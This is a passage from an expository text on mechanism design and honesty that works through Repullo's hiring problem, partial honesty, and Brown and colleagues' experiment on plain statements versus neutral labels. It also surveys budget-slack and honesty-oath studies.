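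In Yan's example, a seller with an outside offer of 1 faces two bidders, each equally likely to have any value between 0.5 and 2. Suppose first that lying has no cost and that the seller must set the same minimum price for both bidders. In the best equilibrium, each bidder says only whether their value is above 1.5. If either says yes, the seller holds an auction with a minimum price of 1.5. If both say no, the seller takes the offer, because the best auction would bring in only 27/32, or about 0.84. By Yan's formulas, the seller earns 1.30 on average, as much as if they could commit to everything in advance.

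Now suppose that the message is a stated value and that a false one has a tiny cost. A bidder with a value of 1.4 cannot win anything at a minimum price of 1.5, so they have no reason to lie and will report 1.4. The seller then knows that an auction with a minimum price of 1.4 will earn more than the offer of 1, and will hold one. But a bidder who expects this would rather report 1.2 and pay less, so the equilibrium fails.

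The threshold therefore cannot be higher than the outside offer. In the example, the only threshold that works is 1. Bidders with values below 1 report them truthfully, and the others report 1. The seller's average falls to 1.15, which is still better than the 1.04 they would get without messages. If the seller can set different terms for each bidder, no threshold works.

Dutta and Sen's mechanism relies on people who tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. The same honesty costs this seller money, because the seller cannot promise to ignore what the low bidders reveal.

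### When the words do not fit the facts

A concrete question has a true answer, but that answer may be a poor guide to what the designer wants to know. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, modelled this with a sender who knows both the facts and how far the literally true statement departs from them. For instance, a job applicant may know that a lucky exam gave them a better grade than they deserved. The grade is s + x, where s is ability and x is luck. The applicant reports r and wants the employer's estimate of their ability, P(r), to be as high as possible. If the applicant knows s exactly, their payoff is

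P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − s)².

The second term is the cost of lying, which grows with the gap between the report and the real grade. The third is the cost of deception, which grows with the gap between what the employer believes and the applicant's real ability. An applicant can lie without deceiving, because an employer who expects everyone to exaggerate by the same amount subtracts that amount.

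Suppose that ability and luck both have a variance of 1, that luck is zero on average, and that e = 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas then give these results:

| Lying cost c | Average exaggeration | Share of the variance in ability that the employer still cannot explain | Applicant's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.18 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |

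When the cost of lying is high, applicants report something close to their real grades, which reflect luck as well as ability. When it is low, they correct for luck, so the employer learns almost everything, but they also exaggerate enormously and bear the cost of doing so. If the cost is exactly zero, reports need not depend on real grades at all, and the employer learns nothing in the kind of equilibrium that Bertomeu and Cheynel study, where reports and beliefs follow straight-line rules.

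A designer who can set both penalties and wants nearly full information should therefore penalise deception heavily and lying only moderately. The sender loses least when the lying penalty is λ/σₓ, where σₓ is the standard deviation of the mismatch between words and facts, and λ measures how well the sender knows the facts (1 if perfectly). In the example this penalty is 1, and the applicant loses 1 on average. The designer can reduce that loss almost to nothing by adding a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading, which lets the designer penalise false statements that mislead nobody only lightly.

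## A hiring problem that payoffs alone cannot solve

The job applicant in the previous example gained by exaggerating. In the hiring problem of Brown and colleagues, beginners who pose as experts gain nothing, but the employer can still pay the wrong people. The problem adds an economic story to Repullo's abstract example with four unnamed outcomes, from *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (1985).

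### Two workers and four contracts

A principal has a delicate job and a routine job for two workers. Each worker is either a beginner or an expert, and only the worker knows which. The principal wants to pay experts a high salary and beginners a low one, to give the delicate job to an expert if there is one, and to split both jobs equally between workers of equal skill. If the principal simply asks the workers what they are, their reports lead to these contracts, where "mixed work" means half of each job:

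| | Worker 2 reports "beginner" | Worker 2 reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 reports "beginner" | Both: low pay, mixed work | Worker 1: low pay, routine work. Worker 2: high pay, delicate work |
| Worker 1 reports "expert" | Worker 1: high pay, delicate work. Worker 2: low pay, routine work | Both: high pay, mixed work |

The contracts are worth different amounts to the two types:

| Contract | Value to an expert | Value to a beginner |
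|---|---|---|
| High pay, mixed work | 4 | 4 |
| High pay, delicate work | 2 | 2 |
| Low pay, mixed work | 1 | 2 |
| Low pay, routine work | 0 | 4 |

Experts like variety, so they prefer mixed work to the whole delicate job. Beginners find delicate work hard. Each half of the delicate job costs a beginner 2, and the high salary is worth 2 to them. Putting the two tables together gives each worker's payoff:

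| | Colleague reports "beginner" | Colleague reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |
| Expert who reports "beginner" | 1 | 0 |
| Beginner who reports "beginner" | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner who reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |

An expert does strictly better by telling the truth, whatever the colleague reports. A beginner gets the same payoff from either report, because claiming to be an expert always brings both the high salary and an extra half of the delicate job, and these cancel out.

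A worker's claim to be an expert does matter to their colleague, who is left with half a delicate job less. Each row of the table shows how much a worker gains when their colleague reports "expert" instead of "beginner". The gain is 2 in every row except the one where an expert pretends to be a beginner. That worker loses 1, but no expert has a reason to pretend.

Truth-telling is therefore a dominant strategy for both workers, but so is claiming to be an expert. Each worker always gets 4 if both claim to be experts, whereas if both tell the truth, two beginners get only 2 each, and an expert working with a beginner gets 2. Neither worker is ever worse off when both claim expertise, so they prefer that equilibrium. Repullo calculated that if each worker thinks the other is equally likely to be of either type, both types expect 3 from the truthful equilibrium and 4 from the other one. But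 when both claim expertise, the principal pays beginners as experts and lets a beginner do half of a delicate job that an expert could have done.

### Equilibria that survive any belief

The principal could look for a better mechanism than a plain question. It should be robust, because the principal rarely knows what the workers believe about each other. This calls for an *ex post equilibrium*, in which nobody would want to change their message even after learning everyone's type, provided the others do what the equilibrium prescribes for their types. If type θᵢ of person i sends the message σᵢ(θᵢ), and g turns messages into outcomes, the condition is

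uᵢ(g(σ(θ)), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θᵢ)

for every person i, every message mᵢ and every combination of types θ. This is weaker than dominance, because a message has to be the best reply only to messages that the others would send in equilibrium, and not to every message they could send.

A robust mechanism must work even when a worker is certain, and right, about the colleague's type. In that case, the worker gets f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) by behaving as their own type does and f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) by imitating another type θᵢ′, so they must like the first outcome at least as much as the second. The same holds for every combination of types, since a worker could be certain of any of them. Truth-telling must therefore be an ex post equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

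The converse is easier, because a message that is best for each possible combination of the others' types is also best on average, whatever probabilities a person gives to those combinations. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris proved that a social choice function can be achieved under all possible beliefs if and only if it can be achieved in an ex post equilibrium. When each person's payoff depends only on their own type, as in the hiring problem, truth-telling must also be a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, because any combination of types the others report is one they could really have.

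The principal's contracts pass this test. The unwanted equilibrium passes it too.

### Why a cleverer mechanism does not help

Brown and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, in a proposition they credit to Repullo. Any mechanism with an ex post equilibrium that always gives the principal's contracts also has an ex post equilibrium that gives both workers high pay and mixed work, whatever their types.

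Suppose the principal has found an elaborate mechanism that works as intended when experts send the message X and beginners send the message Y. Two experts both send X, and they get high pay and mixed work. Now suppose that both workers send X whatever their types:

- An expert has no reason to switch, because in the intended equilibrium X is an expert's best reply to X.
- A beginner gets 4. In the intended equilibrium, a beginner with an expert colleague also faces X, replies with Y and gets low pay and routine work, which is worth 4. If any message did better than that against X, the beginner would send it and the intended equilibrium would fail. So a beginner cannot get more than 4 by switching.

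The general proof has the same two steps. Let δ be any ex post equilibrium of the direct mechanism, such as "everyone reports expert", and let σ be the intended equilibrium of the elaborate mechanism, so that g(σ(θ)) = f(θ). Each person now behaves as σ prescribes for the type they would have reported under δ. Then for every message mᵢ,

uᵢ(g(σ(δ(θ))), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(σᵢ(θᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(δ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(δ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))), θᵢ).

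The left-hand term is the payoff from f(δ(θ)), and the middle term is the payoff from f(θᵢ, δ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)). The first inequality holds because δ is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism. The second holds because σ is an equilibrium when the others really have the types they are imitating.

Fines do not help, because two real experts would send the same messages as two beginners who both send X, and would pay the same fine. The principal also cannot reward a beginner for exposing the lie, as Maskin's mechanism would, because any message that gave a beginner a payoff above 4 when the colleague sends X would also tempt beginners whose colleague really is an expert.

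The second inequality in the proof requires each person's payoff to depend only on their own type. If it also depended on the others' true types, a message that is best against real experts might not be best against beginners who imitate them. Whitmeyer could remove the joint lie of two reporters by adding a third message because each reporter's payoff in that model depends on whether the other is lying, and so on the other's type.

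Repullo's main concern was a mechanism with three messages per person, in which each person has only one dominant strategy and those strategies give the right outcomes. The direct mechanism built from it using the revelation principle has additional dominant strategies that give wrong outcomes. Repullo proved that the original mechanism already had these wrong outcomes as Nash equilibrium outcomes, because every Nash equilibrium outcome of the direct mechanism is also one of the original. The same holds when people are unsure of one another's types, whatever their beliefs. Since nobody has a theory of how people choose between equilibria, Repullo concluded that a designer should require full implementation.

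The hiring problem is unusually hard. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, describe a beginner's false claim as a *bossy* dominant strategy, meaning that it never leaves the beginner worse off but changes what happens to somebody else. They point out that most rules economists recommend for markets and votes have no such strategy. In a second-price auction, for example, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder can raise the winner's price at no cost by bidding more. But the same bid could win the auction at a price above the bidder's own value, so it is not a dominant strategy.

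### Honesty against kindness

The proof assumes, like the rest of the standard theory, that workers care only about outcomes. A preference for honesty breaks this assumption, and in theory a very weak one is enough. If a beginner is partially honest, in Dutta and Sen's sense of lying only for a better outcome, the tie between the two reports disappears. With a lying cost c, the beginner's payoffs become:

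| | Colleague reports "beginner" | Colleague reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner who reports "beginner" | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner who reports "expert" | 2 − c | 4 − c |

For any c above zero, truth-telling is strictly dominant for beginners as well as experts, so the truthful equilibrium is the only one, whatever the workers believe about each other. This works only if the principal asks a concrete question, because with neutral labels the tie would remain.

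Saporiti (2014), in *Securely implementable social choice rules with partially honest agents*, proved a general version of this result. A mechanism *securely* implements a rule if dominant strategies give the right outcome and every Nash equilibrium does too. This is very hard to achieve without honesty. For example, when voters choose among options on a line and each prefers options closer to their favourite, only a dictatorship is both efficient and securely implementable. If everyone is partially honest, a rule is securely implementable whenever truth-telling is a dominant strategy in its direct mechanism, so the rule that chooses the median voter's favourite is securely implementable. To see why, suppose an equilibrium gave a wrong outcome. Somebody must be lying, and since truth-telling is dominant, that person could switch to the truth without getting a worse outcome. A partially honest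 person would switch, so the lie could not be part of an equilibrium.

The hiring problem needs more than one partially honest worker, although Saporiti wrote in an earlier working paper that one partially honest person is enough. Suppose both workers are beginners and only worker 1 is partially honest. Worker 1 tells the truth, but worker 2 can still claim to be an expert and get the high salary and the whole delicate job. Dutta and Sen's mechanism needs only one partially honest person because everyone knows the state, so one person can contradict a lie about another. In the hiring problem, no one else knows a worker's type, so every beginner has to be partially honest.

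Kindness works against honesty here. A beginner who claims to be an expert gives the colleague 2 more. Suppose a beginner counts each unit of the colleague's payoff as worth α units of their own. The lie then gains them 2α and costs them c, so they tell the truth only if

c > 2α.

A beginner who cares about the colleague one-tenth as much as about themselves will tell the truth only if their lying cost is above 0.2. Someone who is only partially honest has no such cost. If they care about the colleague at all, they prefer the outcome of lying, so they lie. Truth-telling is then no longer an equilibrium, and every beginner's only sensible choice is to claim to be an expert. The designer therefore needs to know how people's dislike of lying compares with their goodwill towards a colleague, and cannot work this out from theory.

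Goodwill can also be self-interested. Two beginners who both lie get 4 each instead of 2, so each may lie in the hope that the other does the same. Neither would gain by telling the truth instead.

### Letting workers decline to answer

Brown and colleagues also considered a mechanism that makes the false claim slightly risky. It gives the workers a third option, declining to state their type. If one worker declines, the principal treats that worker as the opposite of whatever type the other reports. If both decline, the principal treats both as beginners. The contracts for the two original reports do not change. This is Repullo's three-message mechanism with the messages expressed in words.

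A beginner's contract and payoff are now as follows:

| Beginner's message | Colleague reports "beginner" | Colleague reports "expert" | Colleague declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | Low pay, mixed: 2 | Low pay, routine: 4 | Low pay, routine: 4 |
| "Expert" | High pay, delicate: 2 | High pay, mixed: 4 | High pay, delicate: 2 |
| Declines | High pay, delicate: 2 | Low pay, routine: 4 | Low pay, mixed: 2 |

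The beginner's message affects the payoff only in the last column, where the colleague declines. If the beginner tells the truth, the principal treats the colleague as an expert, and the colleague takes on the delicate job. If the beginner claims to be an expert, the principal treats the colleague as a beginner, and the real beginner has to do the whole delicate job. Telling the truth therefore weakly dominates both claiming to be an expert and declining.

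An expert still does best by telling the truth:

| Expert's message | Colleague reports "beginner" | Colleague reports "expert" | Colleague declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Expert" | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Declines | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If people never send weakly dominated messages, everyone tells the truth. Palfrey and Srivastava proved in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* that this assumption is enough to avoid unwanted equilibria whenever each person's payoff depends only on their own type.

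But the workers' preferred equilibrium survives, as the proposition requires. If the colleague is sure to report "expert", a beginner gets 4 from every message and has no reason to change, and an expert gets 4 from the truth and nothing from the other two messages. Falsely claiming to be an expert lowers a beginner's payoff only if the colleague declines, and declining is weakly dominated for both types. The result of deleting weakly dominated messages also depends on the order. Deleting them all at once leaves only the truth, but deleting the option to decline first restores the original contract table, in which the false claim is dominant.

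The risk is also small. If the colleague declines with probability q, lying costs a beginner 2q on average. A beginner colleague still gains 2 from the lie, whatever message they send. With a lying cost c and a concern α for the colleague, the beginner now tells the truth if

c + 2q > 2α.

If one colleague in twenty declines, the new option adds only 0.1 to the left-hand side. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, false claims fell far more when making one meant telling an explicit lie than when this option was added.

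Velez and Brown give another reason to expect only a modest improvement. They assume that people choose better-paid messages more often and equally paid ones equally often, and keep only the equilibria that such behaviour can approach. In the original mechanism a beginner's two reports always pay the same, so beginners lie half the time, and the principal correctly identifies two beginners only a quarter of the time. They prove that no mechanism with dominant strategies solves this problem for all beliefs, even if every worker thinks the colleague could be of either type. In the extended mechanism, for instance, one worker may always tell the truth while the other, when a beginner, picks one of the three messages at random. The three messages pay that beginner the same because the truthful worker never declines.

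The third option also lets honest beginners help a colleague without lying. If the colleague reports "beginner", a worker who declines gets the delicate job and the colleague gets routine work, which is worth 4 to a beginner instead of 2. The worker has said nothing false, but the principal has still hired a beginner as an expert.

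## The hiring experiment: plain statements against neutral labels

A beginner's choice between honesty and kindness depends on how strong each motive is. Brown and colleagues tested this by having 159 students at Texas A&M University play the hiring problem for money in April and May 2021.

### Four versions of one game

The students took part in 14 sessions of 9 or 12 people. Two thirds of them were workers throughout, and the rest were "staffers", who stood in for the principal. In each round a computer randomly grouped two workers with a staffer and drew a new type for each worker, beginner or expert with equal probability. Workers knew their own type but not their colleague's.

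The workers' payoffs were those in the hiring problem, in dollars. The staffer made no decisions and earned $5 if the workers' messages identified both types correctly, $3 if they identified one, and $1 if they identified neither. Brown and colleagues added the staffer, who is not in Repullo's example, so that a false claim would hurt somebody and the workers could not excuse it as a white lie. They also set the payoffs so that the three people together earn the same whether both workers tell the truth or both claim to be experts. With two beginners, for instance, the three earn $2 + $2 + $5 if both workers tell the truth and $4 + $4 + $1 if both lie.

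A beginner's decision in the direct mechanism is therefore easy to describe. Claiming to be an expert takes $2 from the staffer, gives it to the colleague and leaves the beginner's own pay unchanged. (The exception is when the colleague is an expert posing as a beginner, which almost never happened.)

Brown and colleagues varied the mechanism and the wording of the messages. Some groups used the direct mechanism, and others used the extended one, which lets workers decline to state their type. Within each, some groups had to make a plain statement by typing "I am a beginner", "I am an expert" or "I decline to state". The others typed "Option A", "Option B" or "Option C". Everyone's screen showed what each combination of messages would pay both workers and the staffer for every pairing of types, so the students with neutral labels could also see whom their choice would hurt.

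The experimenters read the instructions aloud and gave the students a quiz on them. After three practice rounds, the students played ten more, and the computer picked one of those ten at random for payment. After every round, all three members of a group saw what the others had chosen and earned. Students earned $13.61 on average for 40 minutes, including a $10 fee for taking part.

### What the workers reported

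| Version | Beginners: truth | Beginners: false claim | Beginners: declined | Experts: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, neutral labels (24 workers) | 20% | 80% | – | 99% |
| Direct, plain statements (24 workers) | 65% | 35% | – | 98% |
| Extended, neutral labels (30 workers) | 27% | 68% | 5% | 100% |
| Extended, plain statements (28 workers) | 51% | 40% | 9% | 97% |

Experts lose money by posing as beginners, and hardly any did so. The students with neutral labels therefore understood the payoff tables.

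In the direct mechanism with neutral labels, beginners chose the expert's option four times out of five. If they had not cared who got the $2, they would have chosen each option about half the time, as Velez and Brown's model assumes. Most favoured the colleague over the staffer. Some may have hoped for the same favour in return, since each worker kept meeting the same five to seven others. Some may also have thought the staffer was getting too much. When a beginner works with an expert, choosing the expert's option leaves the beginner's pay at $4, raises the expert's from $2 to $4 and cuts the staffer's from $5 to $3.

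Plain statements raised the beginners' rate of truth-telling from 20% to 65%. They also made it less common for both workers in a pair to choose the expert's option, as they do in the equilibrium they prefer. In the direct mechanism with neutral labels, both did so in 73 of 120 pairs, or 60.8%. Some of these were pairs of real experts telling the truth. Both workers chose the option that matched their own type in 34 pairs, so at least 39 of the 73 included a beginner posing as an expert. Brown and colleagues adjusted for the mix of types and estimated that, compared with the direct mechanism with neutral labels, plain statements made this choice by both workers less common by 39 percentage points in the direct mechanism and 38 in the extended one.

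The option to decline had a much smaller effect. With neutral labels, it reduced the workers' preferred outcome by 11 points, with a margin of error from a 26-point fall to a 5-point rise. The option makes a false claim risky only if colleagues decline. Workers declined 2.7% of the time with neutral labels and 4.6% with plain statements, so a false claim cost a beginner an average of 5 cents and 9 cents respectively. Brown and colleagues point out that ignoring such a small loss is not irrational.

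Adding the option to decline may have made beginners less likely to tell the truth when the statements were plain. They told the truth 51% of the time with the option and 65% without it, though the difference could be chance. Some of the 9% who declined may have wanted to help a colleague without lying, but beginners also made slightly more false claims when they had the option. These results give a designer who already asks a plain question no reason to add it.

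Some people lied whatever the wording. In the groups with neutral labels, 16 of 24 workers and 17 of 30 chose the expert's option in all ten rounds. A truthful worker would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing this, because they would have to be an expert in every round. With plain statements, only 4 of 24 and 4 of 28 chose that option every time, or about one in seven. In the Zurich die-rolling experiment, where students could earn more by lying, up to 22% always claimed the maximum.

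Workers in the same session could influence one another, so the safest comparison is between session averages. Seven sessions used plain statements and seven used neutral labels. The p-value for beginners' truth-telling is 0.001, close to the lowest possible for this test with seven sessions on each side, so hardly any session with neutral labels can have been as truthful as even the least truthful session with plain statements.

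### Where the money went

If every worker had told the truth, staffers would have averaged $5 a round and the two workers $6 together. If every worker had claimed to be an expert, the averages would have been $3 and $8. In the direct mechanism with neutral labels, staffers earned $3.27 and the workers $7.52, so the workers got most of the extra $2 that joint lying could give them.

Plain statements raised the staffer's pay by $0.90 and lowered the workers' combined pay by $1.01. The staffer's gain follows from the table of reports. On average one of the two workers is a beginner, 45 more in every hundred beginners told the truth, and each of those 45 left the staffer with another $2. The workers lost slightly more than the staffer gained, probably because a few more experts mistakenly posed as beginners (2.4%, against 0.9% with neutral labels). Each such mistake costs the staffer and the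 two workers between $5 and $8 in total.

The staffer earned $0.77 more and the workers $0.89 less in the extended mechanism with plain statements than in the direct mechanism with neutral labels. The option to decline by itself raised the staffer's earnings by only $0.29, a marginally significant difference.

### How much dislike of lying this takes

These results do not show that the students disliked lying very much. Let α again be the weight that a beginner gives the colleague's pay compared with their own, and let σ be the weight they give the staffer's. A false claim moves $2, but only one round in ten counted, so it moves 20 cents on average. With a lying cost c, the beginner tells the truth if

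c > 0.20 × (α − σ).

Someone who values the colleague's dollar at 10 cents more than the staffer's will tell the truth if they would give up more than 2 cents to avoid lying. The 45 points are therefore evidence that many people's dislike of lying outweighs a mild wish to help a colleague. An experimenter could measure that dislike in money by offering beginners a small bonus for claiming to be experts and raising it until they did.

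The die-rolling experiments suggest that many people would resist lying for a while. Accounting research on budgets, in which the person who lies keeps the money, suggests the same.

### Requests and assertions

In these budget experiments, a subordinate knows the true cost of a project and the superior does not. The subordinate can ask for too much and keep the difference, which accountants call *slack*. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, compared two ways of asking. The subordinate either stated the cost as a fact or proposed how to divide the profit. If a project brings in 200, saying "the cost is 140" has the same result as offering the superior 60, but only the statement about cost can be a lie.

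Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, ran a version in which the superior could reject the budget. The cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 experimental dollars, five of which were worth $1. Each version had 15 subordinates and 15 superiors, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and were paid for one round.

| | Slack taken with a proposal | Slack taken with a factual statement |
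|---|---|---|
| Subordinate does not know what the superior has left | 61% | 41% |
| Subordinate knows what the superior has left | 56% | 49% |

In the first row, the change of wording led subordinates to give up about 20 of the 100 experimental dollars they could have taken on average, or $4 in a round that counted. That is much more than any beginner gave up in the hiring experiment. The superiors' average profit rose from 30 to 49.

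In the second row, the effect of the wording is much smaller and only marginally significant. The subordinates knew that the superior had spent everything on their salary and would earn only the project's profit. Douthit and Stevens argue that this made people think about fair shares instead of honesty. Participants who could compare pay also agreed more strongly that they wanted both sides to earn the same. In the hiring experiment, participants could see everybody's pay and the wording still had a large effect, perhaps because a beginner had nothing to gain personally from lying.

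Rankin and colleagues found that factual statements reduced slack only when the subordinate had the final say. When the superior decided, the wording made no difference. They suggest that people then treated the budget as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself. The staffer in the hiring experiment could not refuse anything, so an employer who haggles with applicants over each contract might get less honesty from a plain question.

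Requiring a statement can even increase deception. Kriss, Nagel and Weber (2013), in *Implicit vs. explicit deception in ultimatum games with incomplete information*, studied bargaining over a sum whose size only the proposer knew. Proposers could mislead the other person through a false statement or through an offer that made the sum look small. They deceived more when they had to make a statement, particularly when the stakes were large, unless they could also promise to be truthful. Unlike in the hiring problem, where a beginner gains nothing from a false claim, a false statement in a negotiation can persuade the other side to accept less.

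### Other things the words may have done

The budget experiments compare two meaningful messages, but in the hiring experiment "Option B" has no meaning of its own. The plain statements may therefore have had effects beyond turning a false claim into a lie.

They also made it obvious which message went with which type. A beginner in the direct mechanism earns the same from both messages, and people with no other reason to choose often pick the option that stands out, which economists call a *focal point*. Someone who has just read that they are a beginner might send "I am a beginner" because it matches.

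Students may also have inferred from the wording what the researchers wanted. Asking people whether they are beginners or experts implies that they should answer truthfully. Neutral labels don't suggest that either option is the proper one for a beginner.

Workers may also have wanted to look honest, which Abeler and colleagues found to be a strong motive in private draws. The staffer saw the workers' messages after every round. If both workers had typed "I am an expert", both had lied if the staffer earned $1, and one had lied if the staffer earned $3. With neutral labels, the staffer lost just as much, but nobody had said anything false. The effect might be smaller for an employer who never finds out how skilled the workers were.

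In an experiment in *How Far Will Managers Go to Look Like a Good Steward* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019), managers decided how much of an investor's money to keep as pay. In one version, they then reported pay and production spending separately, and could pass off pay as production costs. Misreporting earned them nothing, since they had already chosen their pay. They still misreported, and they returned no more to investors than managers who reported only the total. In a second experiment, managers could choose between the two kinds of report. About 70% chose the detailed one, and most of these then falsified it, although they could have kept the same money without lying by reporting only the total. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues conclude that the managers cared far more about looking like good stewards than about being honest. Unlike lies in the hiring experiment, which could expose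 the workers, these lies made the managers look better.

Finally, honesty may have spread from one worker to another. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012), managers reported costs to a head office that paid whatever they claimed. Managers lied more when an assistant shared the gain, whether or not the assistant knew about the lie. They lied less if they knew that the assistant preferred an honest report. A worker who sees colleagues type "I am a beginner" may likewise conclude that they do not want anyone to lie for them. A small difference in the first round could then grow over the next nine. Brown and colleagues pool the ten rounds, so their averages do not separate this spread from the effect of the wording.

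### Treatments that would separate the explanations

Two more versions of the experiment would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Message for claiming to be an expert | Shows which type it is for | Is a lie if false | Others can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option B" | No | No | Yes |
| "Option B, intended for experts" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I am an expert", kept private | Yes | Yes | No |
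| "I am an expert", shown to the group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brown and colleagues ran the versions in the first and last rows. A beginner who picks "Option B, intended for experts" breaks the designer's rules but says nothing untrue. If beginners were nearly as truthful with this label as with plain statements, the focal point and the researchers' apparent wishes would explain most of the effect. If they still chose Option B 80% of the time, the dislike of lying or of being caught would explain it. Comparing the last two rows would show how much being seen matters. In the private version, the experimenters would have to pay staffers an average over many rounds, because a $1 payment for a single round reveals that both workers lied.

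Researchers also disagree about whether people dislike lying in itself. In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, a sender saw the result of a die roll and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Both earned $20 if the guess was right and $30 if it was wrong, but only the sender knew this. Even so, 35% of the senders told the truth, which many researchers took as a sign that some people will not tell even a lie that benefits everyone. Vanberg objected in *Who never tells a lie* that most of these truthful senders expected the receiver not to believe them, so they could expect to earn more by telling the truth. Vanberg's own two experiments found no evidence of a pure dislike of lying. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why do people tell the truth*, using a design in which, by their account, only a dislike of lying could lead anyone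 to tell the truth.

Vanberg's objection does not apply to the hiring experiment, because the mechanism turns each message into a contract automatically and a worker could not expect anyone to disbelieve it. A designer who will ask the question in plain words and make the answers visible may not need to know which explanation is right, since only the combined effect matters. The explanations matter more when conditions change. For example, if answers became private, a focal point would still influence them, but a wish to look honest would not.

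### One university, small sums and no talking

The experiment had 106 workers, all from one university's pool of volunteers. They could not talk to one another, and university rules at the time required them to wear masks and sit six feet apart. Two workers applying for real jobs might talk beforehand, and if they agreed to lie for each other, each would feel that breaking the agreement was a betrayal. Plain statements might then do little to deter lying. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, pairs had to state false numbers to profit together, and they usually did.

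Larger sums could make lying more or less common. A lie that gives a colleague $2,000 is a bigger favour, but it also does more harm to the employer. In the die-rolling experiments, lying changed little with the stakes, but those participants were lying for their own gain.

The types were also artificial. A computer told the students they were beginners, so "I am an expert" was plainly false, but only about a role in a game. Some people may find it easier to lie about such a role than about their own abilities. But real applicants can often persuade themselves that they are experts, in which case they are not lying when they say so.

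### Who pays for the workers' honesty

The total pay in this experiment was nearly fixed, so asking the plain question mostly moved money from the workers to the staffer. Outside the laboratory, giving the delicate job to a real expert should add value. An employer could then raise both workers' salaries by the same amount and leave everybody better off. But the employer doesn't need to, because it gets the honest answers without the raise.

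The beginners who told the truth lost nothing, since lying would not have earned them more. This is fairer to scrupulous people than the prize in the section on costly lies, which an honest type B lost to a less honest one. Here the honest worker's colleague loses instead, earning $2 less whenever the honest worker turns out to be a beginner, or $1 less a round on average. Workers who could choose their teammates would therefore do better with a known liar, and an employer who lets teams form freely might find that nobody wants to work with the honest applicants.

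The pay figures also leave out a loss to beginners who want to help a colleague. Neutral labels let them help without lying, but with plain statements they must either lie and feel bad about it or give up the chance to help. They are worse off by whichever of the two matters less to them. This applies to the 35% who went on lying as well as to those who stopped.

Whether it is wrong to use people's honesty in this way depends partly on whose money is at stake. The beginners' extra pay came from a staffer who had no say and could not retaliate. If the job were surgery and the staffer a patient, few people would object to a question that made it harder for unqualified surgeons to cover for each other. The case is less clear if the workers are badly paid and can only get a raise by lying together. Their employer then profits from their reluctance to lie, which the employer may not share. In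 both cases the workers know the rules and the effects of their answers, so the designer isn't deceiving them.

Workers who feel cheated may stop being honest. The managers in Church and colleagues' experiment lied more when someone else shared the gain, which the researchers explained by saying that the managers had a better excuse. An employer known to use honest answers against the people who give them would give workers another excuse to lie.

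## Oaths, vague answers and delegated reports

Besides asking applicants a plain question, an employer can have them swear to answer honestly, accept vague answers, let someone else answer for them, or explain exactly how each answer affects their pay. Experimenters have tested all four. In one experiment, the share of honest people ranged from about 15% to 95%, depending on how they submitted the same die rolls.

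### Twenty-one oaths

An oath doesn't change what a person gains by lying, so it can work only by making the lie feel worse. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 oaths with no oath in an online tax game with 21,506 people from the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then stated their income and paid tax only on what they stated. The researchers measured compliance as stated income divided by real income.

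Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (IESE Business School, 2025), a summary from one researcher's school, compliance averaged 86% across the experiment and the average oath added 3.9 points. Compliance without an oath must therefore have been about 82%, and the best oath cut hidden income from about 18% of the total to about 9%.

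The most effective oath was a specific promise to report final income from the sorting task honestly. The second most effective stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Oaths that mentioned how most other participants behave did moderately well, while appeals to morality or to responsibility for others had little effect. Perhaps people who make a general promise to be honest can decide that a small understatement doesn't count, which is harder after a promise about one particular number.

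The 44 researchers who proposed and selected the oaths were experts on dishonesty, but experts did not predict which oaths would work best, and laypeople did even worse. A quick trial cannot easily identify the best oath either, since Zickfeld and colleagues had almost 1,000 people per oath and still found no clear benefit for 11 of the 21. The safest starting point is a wording close to that of the most effective oath in their study.

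The way people take the oath matters less. Having them retype it instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. Oaths placed directly before the report did slightly better than oaths placed before the sorting task, but the difference could be chance. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* found no benefit from moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top, which was once a popular proposal for tax returns.

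Oaths also leave a lot of lying in place. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* reports an experiment in which online workers flipped a coin ten times and reported the number of heads. Honest reports would average 5. Workers who had not sworn an oath averaged 6.33 and those asked to swear one averaged 6.06, so the oath removed about a fifth of the exaggeration. The share who claimed ten heads, which should happen about once in a thousand times, fell from 17.8% to 12.9%. The oath had no detectable effect among the other workers, so it seems to have stopped some of the most brazen lies but few of the smaller ones. All but two of the workers asked to swear agreed, so a designer cannot identify liars by seeing who refuses.

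### Swearing before an auction

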